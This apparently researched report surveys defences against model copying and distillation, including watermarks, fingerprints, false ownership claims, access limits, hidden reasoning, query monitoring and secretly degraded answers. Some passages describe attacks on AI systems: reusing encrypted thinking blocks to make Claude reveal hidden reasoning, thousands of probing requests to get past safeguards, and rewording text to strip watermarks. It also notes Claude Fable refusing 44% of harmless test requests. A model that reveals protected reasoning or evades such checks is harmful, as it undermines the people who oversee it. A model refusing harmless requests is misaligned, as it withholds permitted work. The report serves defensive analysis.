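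Jia and colleagues found that marked classifiers tend to process the secret inputs with different neurons from those they use for ordinary inputs. This is why the mark barely affects accuracy, and also why it doesn't carry over to a copy. To entangle the two kinds of input, they add a term to the loss that rewards the network for representing both in the same way. If the owner wants a handwritten 1 with a small white square to count as a 7, the network has to recognise it with much the same neurons as a real 7. A copy that learns to recognise 7s from the network's answers then tends to learn the mark too.

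The table shows how often the copies gave the secret answer to marked inputs, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models. The last column shows how much accuracy the original model lost by using the entangled mark instead of the ordinary one.

| Task | Ordinary mark in the copy | Entangled mark in the copy | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 |
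| Clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 |
| Clothing, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 |

On average, entangling raised the mark's survival from 5.77% to 38.39% and lowered accuracy by 0.81 points. The mark was also hard to remove by pruning, which deletes neurons that ordinary inputs seldom activate. In tests on two datasets, pruning brought the mark's survival below 20% only when the copy lost more than 40 points of accuracy.

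The results for photographs are less reassuring. Even the original ten-class model gave the secret answer only about 26% of the time. The team calculates that fewer than 100 queries would still be enough to claim ownership of the copy with 95% confidence. That is a weak standard for an accusation, because an owner who screened 200 unrelated models would expect about ten false alarms.

Another method, DAWN, puts the watermark in the answers customers receive. It returns wrong labels for a small, secretly chosen fraction of queries, and a copy trained on these answers learns the errors. Honest customers get some of the wrong answers too.

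### Marking text with green words

A language model's owner can mark every answer by slightly favouring certain tokens. In the method described in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the program that runs the model uses the last few tokens and a secret key to choose a random share of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, as the "green" tokens. It adds a fixed amount to their logits and then picks the next token as usual. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so readers see no obvious pattern, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

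Adding 3 to a green word's logit multiplies its odds against any red word by e³, or about 20. If every word were equally likely, this would raise the total probability of green words from 25% to 87%. But if the model gives one red word a 99.9% probability, that probability falls only to about 98%. Code, quotations and short factual answers therefore carry a weaker mark than open-ended prose.

The test asks whether a text has more green words than chance would explain. If γ is the green share and T the number of words, an unmarked text should have about γT green words. For a text with G green words, the score is

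z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Suppose a 200-word text contains 80 green words and the green share is 25%. The expected number is 50, and the typical chance variation is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 200), or about 6.12. The text has 30 more green words than expected, so z = 30/6.12, or about 4.9.

Under a normal curve, the chance of a score this high is about one in 2 million, but word counts don't follow that curve exactly, and the binomial formula gives about one in 450,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the z-score causes more false alarms than expected. It adds that the binomial calculation is strictly valid only if the program assigns each word's colour independently, rather than fixing the exact size of the green list.

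Editing the text weakens the evidence. If the green list depends on the previous two words, replacing one word can change the colour of that word and the next two. Paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back, can remove much of the watermark.

The program that adds the mark is separate from the weight file, so anyone who has the file for an open-weight model can run the model without the mark. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) describes two ways to build the mark into the weights. The owner can train the model on marked text or train it to match the probabilities of a marked version. Further training can still alter the mark.

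### Detecting that someone trained on marked text

A student model trained on watermarked answers becomes more likely to use some of the same green words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used this side effect to test for distillation. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then trained a Llama 1 model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples.

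Counting green words in the student's answers reveals very little, because the student learned to prefer them only when they follow word sequences that occurred in its training data. The owner has to recreate those sequences. An owner who has the student's weights can feed it marked text and check whether the words it predicts are green. An owner with only API access prompts it with marked instructions and scores only words that follow sequences common in the marked text. In the experiment, this took about 1.5 million tokens of answers, or around 10,000 queries.

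The evidence also depends on whether the owner kept the answers the suspect received. In the table, p is the probability of evidence at least this strong if the developer had not trained on marked text.

| What the owner kept | With the suspect's weights | With only its answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers sent to the suspect | p below 10⁻³⁰ when 1% of the training data is marked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ when 1% is marked |
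| None of those answers | p below 10⁻⁵ when 5% is marked | p below 10⁻⁵ when about 10% is marked |

The bottom row is more realistic for a distiller who hides behind thousands of false accounts. The percentages refer to the fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether the method would work if a developer mixed the answers into the trillions of tokens used for a model's main training.

Without a correction, this test would lead to false accusations, because the prompts contain marked text and any model that repeats phrases from its prompt will produce too many green words. Before Sander and colleagues corrected for this, models never trained on marked text got an average p below 10⁻³⁰ in the API test. When the team excluded sequences that appeared in the prompt and counted each remaining sequence only once, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

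The watermark is also harder to detect in the student when more preceding words determine the green list. In one API test, p was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding word, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. A longer sequence recurs less often in the training data, so the student has fewer chances to learn which words should follow it.

#### Removing the trace

Training the student again on human-written text weakened the trace but didn't erase it. With 10% marked data, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which would still be strong evidence. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) notes that earlier research on watermark removal focused on cleaning marked texts, not the models trained on them.

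A distiller can have another model reword the answers before training on them. This should remove much of the trace, because a word's colour depends on the exact words before it. The reasoning that makes the answers valuable can survive. Rewording requires an extra pass over the data and may introduce errors, so the mark is more likely to expose distillers who don't know about it or don't bother to remove it.

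### The mark in Claude

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text. This scheme marks text by running a secret tournament between candidate words, whose outcome depends on the preceding tokens. Desyatirikov had no access to Anthropic's detector, so he tried to find the mark with a published test. He asked the model to copy a number and then choose one of four fruits, and repeated this with many numbers. If the mark is active, the last digits should consistently shift the choice of fruit.

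None of ten initial set-ups detected the mark in Claude Fable 5.1, although the same test worked on an open model that Desyatirikov had marked himself. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word if the sequence before it has already occurred. If Claude's version also counts sequences in the user's prompt, asking it to copy a number switches off the mark in the text that the test checks. Desyatirikov reproduced this effect on the open model but couldn't establish whether Claude works the same way.

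He then asked Claude to remove the spaces from a long number, so that the finished sequence didn't appear in the prompt. Fable showed a shift in this version, but two older Claude models that had no mark at the time did not. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand. An unmarked open model also showed a shift as large as Fable's. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began marking the two older models and one of them developed a similar shift without refusing any requests.

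An outsider who finds no mark therefore hasn't shown that the mark is absent. Anthropic is in a better position because it has the key, but the announced mark came too late for the exchanges counted in its September 2026 report, since those exchanges ended in July.

### Using the training data as a fingerprint

An owner who added no mark may still be able to use their private training data as evidence. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) builds on the observation that classifiers tend to place their training examples further from the boundaries between classes than other examples. A copy inherits some of this pattern, even if the thief never saw the data.

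The owner can measure the distance through an API that returns only labels. They take a picture, keep adding the same random noise until the label changes, and count the steps. They repeat this in 30 random directions and combine the results into one score with a small network trained on their own model.

Averaging over many pictures can reveal a difference that a single picture barely shows. Suppose training pictures take 10.5 steps on average and other pictures take 10, and that the number typically varies by one step from picture to picture. A single count of 10 or 11 is almost useless for telling which kind a picture is. With 50 pictures of each kind, the typical error in the difference between the averages is only 0.2 steps. A difference of 0.5 is two and a half times that, and chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

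In most of the experiments, Maini and colleagues needed fewer than 50 private pictures to keep the false alarm rate to 1%. They also tried the test with only ten. For copies trained on the answers of a ten-class photograph classifier, p was about 10⁻⁴. For copies of a 100-class classifier, p was about 0.1 through an API and 0.01 with access to the copy's weights. The method is therefore much less certain for some distilled copies than for a stolen file, for which p was 10⁻⁴² or lower through the API. For the independently trained models, p was always above 0.5.

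A positive result shows that two models share training data, directly or through a teacher, but not that one is a copy of the other. A competitor's model lawfully trained on the same data would also test positive. This seriously limits the test for language models, which learn largely from public web pages that many developers collect. An owner could test with private material instead, such as answers written by its own staff, but a distilled student may have learned very little of it.

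### Fingerprints of language models

Other fingerprints of language models work better for identifying a copied weight file than a distilled model, because a distilled model has its own weights. Similar weights can reveal that two models have a common origin, and the geometry of a model's outputs can identify its last layer.

A distilled copy may be identifiable by habits it learned from its teacher, and methods that compare answers, such as LLMmap, may reveal them. Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude may be one of these habits, but a developer can prevent it by deleting the name from the training data.

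For image classifiers, researchers have tried to construct fingerprints that survive distillation. The owner trains some copies on the target's outputs and some independent models on the true labels, then searches for slightly altered pictures that the target and its copies misclassify but the independent models don't. A suspect that makes the same mistakes on these pictures is probably a copy, provided the owner carried out the search honestly.

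### Accusing an innocent developer

An owner can cheat by leaving out the independent models and choosing pictures that fool almost any classifier. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this fraud works against both watermarks and fingerprints. The accuser trains a model, prepares 100 altered pictures that fool it and several others, and registers them as secret triggers. An independent model that a competitor releases later makes many of the same mistakes, so it appears to be stolen. The one-in-40-million calculation does not protect against this, because it assumes that the secret labels are unrelated to how other models classify the pictures.

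The fraud succeeds more easily when a judge requires fewer matches. A lenient judge could set the threshold halfway between the match rates of independent models and real copies, while a strict one could require as many matches as the least similar real copy produces. The table shows results for Adi's trigger method when the accuser's model and the innocent one had different training data and architectures.

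| Innocent model | Halfway threshold | Strict threshold | Matches with the false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 23.5% | 32.0% | 72.6% |
| Amazon's Rekognition, faces | 42.4% | 59.0% | 68.4% |

The team tested six methods, including entangled marks, DAWN and dataset inference, and false claims beat the halfway threshold every time. They write that only one method withstood any claims under the strict threshold, but their tables show that DAWN also did in one CIFAR-10 test, where the match rate was 69.3%, below the 76% threshold. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card, excluding the time to train the helper models. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose own model was only 75% accurate could still beat the halfway threshold for every method when accusing a model that was 86.3% accurate.

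#### Registration and other replies

Adi and colleagues had already recommended registering marks in advance. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment on a time-stamped public record. The commitment is a string that fixes the pictures and labels without revealing them. This prevents an accuser from inventing triggers after seeing the suspect's model, but it doesn't prevent the attack by Liu and colleagues, because their accuser registers the false triggers before the innocent model exists.

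A more promising check is for the judge to train several independent models and try the triggers on them. If these models also appear stolen, the judge rejects the claim. An accuser who could query the judge's models might design triggers that don't flag them, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims. Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers. For fingerprints, the judge would need to do this only when a dispute arises, but for watermarks the owner would have to involve the judge before releasing each model.

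Developers can also protect themselves by training their models to resist altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, this reduced false matches from 94.3% to 32.5% and accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. A 32.5% match rate would still exceed the 29% halfway threshold in the table if the judge left that threshold unchanged.

*FIT-Print* (2025) found that three other fingerprinting methods were vulnerable to false claims, and proposed targeted fingerprints as a remedy. As in impersonation, getting a particular wrong answer is harder than getting any wrong answer. But a target alone isn't enough, because entangled marks and DAWN already require a particular wrong answer, and false claims succeeded against both.

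Registration is more useful for marks in text, where a dishonest accuser could try one secret key after another on someone else's text. After trying about 450,000 keys, they could expect to find one that gives 80 green words out of 200 by chance. Registering a single key before the text exists prevents this. The judge should still test the key on unrelated human writing, in case the accuser searched for one that makes common phrases green.

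### What a result supports

Even an honest, well-designed test leaves some explanations open.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Other explanations for a positive result | Why a negative result doesn't clear the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect runs my file | Trigger inputs; similar weights | The suspect licensed the model or started from the same public one | Further training may have removed the triggers |
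| The suspect trained on my model's answers | Entangled marks; traces of green words | The suspect bought the answers or found them on the web | The suspect reworded the answers, or the trace is too weak |
| The suspect trained on my data | Dataset inference | The suspect obtained the data lawfully | A copy made from answers may retain too little of the pattern |
| This text came from my model | A count of green words | The text quotes marked passages | The text is short, edited or predictable |

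The second row matters for the 2026 accusations. A trace of Claude's mark in a Chinese model could show that the model was trained on Claude's answers, but not that the developer opened false accounts to collect them. Account records are better evidence of the false accounts.

Deliberate marks have also played little part in the other disputes. Mistral's watermark may have helped it trace the leak of Miqu, but nobody contested that the model was Mistral's. In the Llama3-V case, the telling evidence was that the model could read ancient bamboo slips, an ability MiniCPM's developers had not intended as a mark.

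## Limits on access and on what a model returns

Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner only after someone has made a copy. To make copying harder, a provider can check who its customers are, limit how much they query the model, return less detail and watch for suspicious patterns of queries. These measures work only against attacks that go through the API, so they can't stop someone from leaking the weight file or extracting parameters with a probe held over a chip.

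### Who may ask

Identity checks make it harder for one developer to pose as thousands of customers. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Each organisation must submit a government-issued ID, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a distiller who wants to verify 5,000 organisations within that period needs IDs from 5,000 people. Anthropic can demand verification when it sees signs of abuse, such as reselling Claude or using it from a country the company doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail.

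No one appears to have published a measurement of how much extraction these checks prevent. One Anthropic case suggests that determined operators get past bans quickly. In May 2026, the company banned every account it had linked to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Sign-up checks also can't stop someone who has stolen an API key from a company that passed them.

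These checks reduce honest users' privacy, and people who lack the right documents or live in an excluded country lose access. Some of them turn to resellers, as the academics in Zhang and colleagues' study of shadow APIs did. Resellers can save their customers' conversations and sell them, and SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from vendors that got them from resellers. Strict checks can therefore lead to more honest users' conversations being sold to distillers.

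### How much one customer may ask

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can make in a given time, so it is most useful against attacks that need many queries. Carlini's team used about 3 million to extract their largest ReLU network, which would take one account more than eight years at a limit of 1,000 a day. Under the same limit, an attacker could still copy the 650-parameter logistic regression on Amazon within a single day, because that attack took only 650 queries.

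Rate limits are a weak defense against distillation because the work is easy to split across accounts. A distiller who wants 200,000 answers a day needs 400 accounts if the limit is 500 per account. If the provider halves the limit, the distiller needs 800 accounts, while an honest customer who was sending 400 requests a day has to stop at 250. With 5,000 accounts, the distiller needs only 40 answers a day from each, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also stop ordinary programmers.

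Daily requests per account varied widely across the 2026 campaigns. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, which a per-account limit might have caught. Xiaomi's accounts averaged only about 13 requests a day, so they could have passed for occasional users, as could the accounts in Moonshot's relay.

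Limits on subscriptions work a little differently, because a customer who pays a fixed monthly fee has a reason to use the service as much as possible. US agencies advise providers to look for subscriptions that run around the clock without human breaks or reach their usage limit soon after they start, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These patterns justify a closer look, but eSecurity Planet cautions that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals. For example, a company may process its invoices overnight.

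### Less detailed answers

A provider can round its probabilities or return only the top label. This helps most against attackers who want to solve for the parameters, because they need precise numbers. For example, the changes that OpenAI and others made to log-probabilities and logit bias have made it far more expensive to learn even a model's width.

Copying a model's behaviour is much harder to prevent by limiting what the model returns. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020) found that returning less information was ineffective against attackers who trained copies on the model's answers. Papernot's team also needed only labels to build copies that helped them fool the original models.

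Hiding the probabilities doesn't reliably protect the training data either. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) repeatedly altered each record slightly and checked whether the model's label stayed the same. As in dataset inference, a label that stays the same through more changes suggests the record was in the training data. These attacks performed about as well as earlier ones that used probabilities.

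A service that returns only labels withholds information that honest users may need. A doctor would treat a diagnosis that a model gives a 51% probability differently from one it gives 99%, but the service returns the same label for both.

### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can't reduce a language model's output to a label, because the text is the product, but it can withhold the reasoning the model writes before its answer. OpenAI did this in September 2024 with its first reasoning model, o1, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Users saw a summary instead. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning too, which it says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

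Hiding a model's reasoning makes its abilities harder to copy more directly than other output limits do, because it withholds the worked solutions that a student model learns most from. Showing only part of the reasoning would be a poor compromise, since most of the benefit to the student model seems to come from the first half.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for honest users to check its work. When Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries in May 2025, developers complained that they could no longer see where an answer had gone wrong. Customers also generally pay for the hidden reasoning tokens, which they can't read or count themselves.

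#### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, even when that reasoning is hidden from the customer. Anthropic's API therefore gives the customer an encrypted record of it, called a thinking block, that Claude can read but the customer can't. The customer's program sends the block back with the next message. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly exploited this by carrying thinking blocks into new sessions and getting Claude to write out what they contained.

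Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a countermeasure that ties each block of Claude's reasoning to the conversation that produced it. When a block comes back, the API returns an error if the earlier messages, the available tools or the developer's standing instructions have changed. Developers can instead have the API discard the block, and Claude then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

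Servers commonly make this kind of check with a keyed hash, a short code calculated from the whole conversation and a secret key. Changing even one word of the conversation almost certainly changes the code, and an attacker without the key can't calculate the new one. An attacker with a genuine encrypted record can therefore use it only in the conversation it came from, where they have less opportunity to trick the model into revealing what the record contains.

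On some models, Anthropic has also tied blocks to accounts, so only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can have Claude read it. This makes it harder for distillers to carry saved transcripts over to new accounts after a ban. It also protects honest users who accidentally publish a transcript with private information inside the encrypted part.

Both protections have gaps. The table shows which models they cover, according to Anthropic.

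| Model | Conversation check | Account check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. But the weaker protection for Opus 5.5 is surprising, since the campaigns in Anthropic's September report mainly targeted earlier Opus models.

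This restriction creates work for developers whose programs edit earlier parts of a conversation for good reasons. Many programs shorten long conversations to save money, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers its own functions for shortening conversations and changing tools, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. Discarding the blocks avoids the error but can use significantly more tokens. Leaving the conversation unchanged does benefit customers, because the API can reuse more of its earlier processing, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

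### Altering every answer

A model's owner can also return answers that remain useful to a reader but mislead a student model trained on them. Orekondy and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Prediction Poisoning* by changing the probabilities the classifiers returned.

In the earlier distillation example, the target's probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so training pushed the student's logits by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. If the provider instead returns 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the first answer is still the most likely, so a customer who reads only the top label sees no difference. But training now pushes the student's logits by −0.05, −0.15 and +0.20, so the student learns to favour the answer to which the target gave the lowest probability.

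The method changes the probabilities the model returns, within a set distance of their true values, to turn the student's training as far as possible from its proper direction. The provider doesn't know which student model the attacker is training, so it calculates the direction with a stand-in network. In the best case, the defence multiplied the attacker's error rate by 85.

An attacker can respond by ignoring the probabilities and training on the top label. If the defence always preserves that label, this attacker gets the same information as it would without the defence. If the defence sometimes changes the label, honest customers get wrong answers. Even when the label is right, a customer who relies on the probabilities would think the third answer in the example was four times as likely as it is.

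#### Reasoning that teaches badly

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to language models in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Their method uses two versions of a small model that stands in for the attacker's student. One version is unchanged, and the other has its weights nudged to make it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. If the nudged version assigns a token a higher probability than the unchanged version does, training a student on that token should make the student worse at the task. The method therefore makes the large model more likely to generate such tokens.

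Suppose the large model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and the method adds −0.4, +0.6 and +0.4 to their logits. The probabilities become about 0.36, 0.62 and 0.03. The model now usually picks the second token, which was already a likely choice. If the first token had started at 0.99, it would still have about a 97% chance, so the method mostly has little effect when only one continuation makes sense.

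In tests on mathematics problems, student models learned much less from these altered solutions than from ordinary ones, even though the stand-in and the real student were different models. The large model's own accuracy also fell as the team strengthened the effect, so every customer would get somewhat less accurate answers. The provider also has to run the stand-in twice for each token. As with a watermark, rewording the solutions with another model might remove the effect.

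### Monitoring queries

A provider that answers normally can still look for signs of extraction in the queries it receives. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) proposed PRADA, one of the first general methods for doing this, for image classifiers. For each new query, PRADA records the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer that the model put in the same class.

For ordinary photographs, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. A customer's distances might be 7, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 13. Many attacks make new queries by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, so their distances might be 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 and 11. PRADA uses a standard statistical test to check how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm when the fit is too poor. It detected every earlier extraction attack it was tested on, with no false alarms.

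Monitoring the distances between queries is better at catching attacks that search for class boundaries than attacks that simply collect labelled examples. An attacker who sends natural photographs, as in *Knockoff Nets*, doesn't create the cluster of short distances that would reveal the attack, but an honest customer who sends successive frames from a video could create one.

#### Why no monitor can catch everything

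In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) considered all defences that judge customers by their queries alone and run in a reasonable time. Ideally, such a defence would let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone from extracting it. Karchmer proved that no such defence can guarantee both for every model that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, provided that a well-known problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe.

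The problem is to find a secret string of bits from noisy clues. If the secret is (1, 0, 1), a clue might consist of the bits (1, 1, 0), which mark the first two places, and the answer "yes", meaning that the secret has an odd number of ones in those places. With enough correct clues, anyone can solve for the secret with school algebra. If some of the answers are wrong at random and the secret is long, nobody knows an efficient method, and the clues look like random bits to anyone who doesn't have the secret. An attacker who holds the secret can use this to disguise queries so that they look like an honest customer's to the provider, and then use the answers to reconstruct the model.

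The theorem rules out guaranteed detection, but detection can still be useful. The theorem concerns attackers far more sophisticated than those in the 2026 campaigns, and a provider has other evidence, such as payment records and network addresses. Distillers can also disguise their queries much more simply by sending real conversations written by honest customers, as Xiaomi and Moonshot allegedly did with Claude.

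#### Why accounts have to be linked

Splitting the work among many accounts also leaves the provider with less evidence about each one. Suppose 10% of an honest customer's requests ask for a full worked solution, compared with 30% of a distiller's. If each account makes only six requests, a distiller's account will ask for about two full solutions on average. But about 11% of honest accounts will also ask for two or more, so the provider can't safely ban an account on that evidence.

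If the provider can show that 5,000 such accounts belong together, it can examine their 30,000 requests as a group. Honest customers would send about 3,000 requests for worked solutions, give or take about 50, while the distiller would send about 9,000, an unmistakable difference. The provider has to link the accounts through something other than these requests, such as shared payment details, because a group selected for asking for worked solutions would look suspicious whoever its members were.

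This is why Anthropic no longer relies on banning accounts one by one and tries to attribute a whole network of accounts to one organisation before acting. Even banning a network may work only temporarily. When Anthropic shut down Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### How many blocks are mistakes

Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs trained to recognise attempts to extract Claude's abilities. In October 2026, the company put their false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even at that rate, more than one block in a thousand could be a mistake.

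Suppose a service receives 100 million requests and 0.5% of them are part of extraction attacks. A classifier that detects 95% of the extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones would catch 475,000 extraction requests, miss 25,000, and flag 99,500 honest requests.

| | Requests | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 500,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 |
| Honest | 99,500,000 | 99,500 | 99,400,500 |
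| Total | 100,000,000 | 574,500 | 99,425,500 |

About 17% of the blocked requests are honest. That share rises if the defence deters attackers. If extraction requests fell to a tenth of their current number, the classifier would catch 47,500 of them and block 99,950 honest requests, so about two-thirds of the blocks would be mistakes even though the classifier was no less accurate.

Anthropic's classifier has two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. In a typical two-stage design, the first stage takes little compute and examines every request, then passes suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough second stage. If the first stage flags 98% of extraction requests and 5% of honest ones, and the second confirms 97% of the flagged extraction requests and 2% of the flagged honest ones, together they detect about 95% of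 extraction requests and block 0.1% of honest ones. When nearly all requests are honest, the second stage examines only about one request in twenty.

A provider can wait for several flags before banning an account. If false flags were independent, an honest customer who made 100 requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one but only about a 0.02% chance of three. But the same people are likely to be falsely flagged repeatedly. A mathematics tutor who always asks for full working may look suspicious every day, while most other customers never will.

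### What Anthropic's measures achieved

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that its new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100, The Straits Times reported. The company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It attributed the reduction to controls on moving reasoning between accounts, the two-stage classifier, and penalties for persistent abusers. The penalties include usage caps and charges for blocked queries, according to The Tribune.

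These figures are all Anthropic's own, and the company can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers have found a method that its classifiers miss, the total will omit what they collect, and the reduction will look larger than it is. The figure is for reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show that distillers also collected fewer final answers, which are useful for training too.

A 99% reduction may still leave a distiller with plenty of training data. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over two weeks in July, and 1% of that is 121,000. The s1 student model improved greatly after training on 1,000 examples. The reduction would matter more to a developer who needs millions of varied examples to train a model the size of Kimi K3, and it raises the cost of each example.

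Charging for blocked requests makes repeated probing more expensive. Anthropic reports that one developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which ones would reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. But a system that charges for blocked requests could mistake an honest customer for a persistent abuser and bill them for answers they never received.

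The measures also cost Anthropic business. The Tribune reported that the company acknowledges turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. This somewhat supports its claim that the measures have had a real effect, since a company has little reason to exaggerate how much business it refuses.

OpenAI uses many of the same defences, including identity checks, hidden reasoning and bans on groups of related accounts. The campaign it disclosed in September was partly an attempt to get round the encryption of its models' reasoning, but without a success rate we can't tell whether its defences worked better or worse than Anthropic's.

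### Secretly giving suspects worse answers

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American developers to go further than blocking suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers they receive, making those answers less useful for training. Help Net Security lists several ways to do this: reducing the depth of the reasoning, reaching the correct answer by a different route, varying the style, and switching the suspect to a less capable model without telling them.

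The proposal relies on secrecy because a distiller who receives plausible answers may keep collecting them instead of trying another account or technique, as a blocked one would know to do. However, the agencies also report that Chinese developers already use quality checks to detect this kind of countermeasure. The same statistical tests that can expose a reseller serving a cheap model could expose a provider that does the same.

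The suggested alterations probably differ a good deal in effect. Shallower reasoning would probably hinder a student model somewhat, since those in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiments learned much less from solutions with missing steps. But a solution that takes a different route can still be correct, and a student model may benefit from seeing both routes.

Accounts differ on how sure a provider should be before it alters an answer. The agencies' summary refers to suspected attempts, whereas Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the alterations as meant for requests the provider is highly confident are malicious. The threshold matters because honest customers can't appeal a decision they don't know about. In the invented example above, 99,500 honest requests would get worse answers instead of error messages. A programmer might use the resulting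 code, and a researcher might publish test results that misrepresent the model.

The agencies advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about secret changes to a model's answers, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But providers first have to recognise these users, and an evaluator who sends thousands of difficult questions looks a lot like a distiller. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, any heavy user may reasonably wonder whether their answers are being downgraded. A visible block is fairer to those customers, and the extra harm from secret changes is hard to justify unless someone shows that they reduce what distillers learn.

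### Moving to another provider

Stronger defences at one company can redirect distillers to another. When Zhipu wanted help with cyber capabilities for its GLM-5.3 model, it first tried Claude Fable, according to Anthropic, but the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to two models whose safeguards they considered weaker. They relied on another American developer's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Zhipu still released GLM-5.3, which the US government's AI testing centre judged the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far, The Tribune reported.

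The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they know about suspicious accounts. A network that sends a few requests to each of several companies may stand out only when the companies compare records. SecureWorld points out that competing developers have no established way to do this, and that the agencies didn't specify who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.
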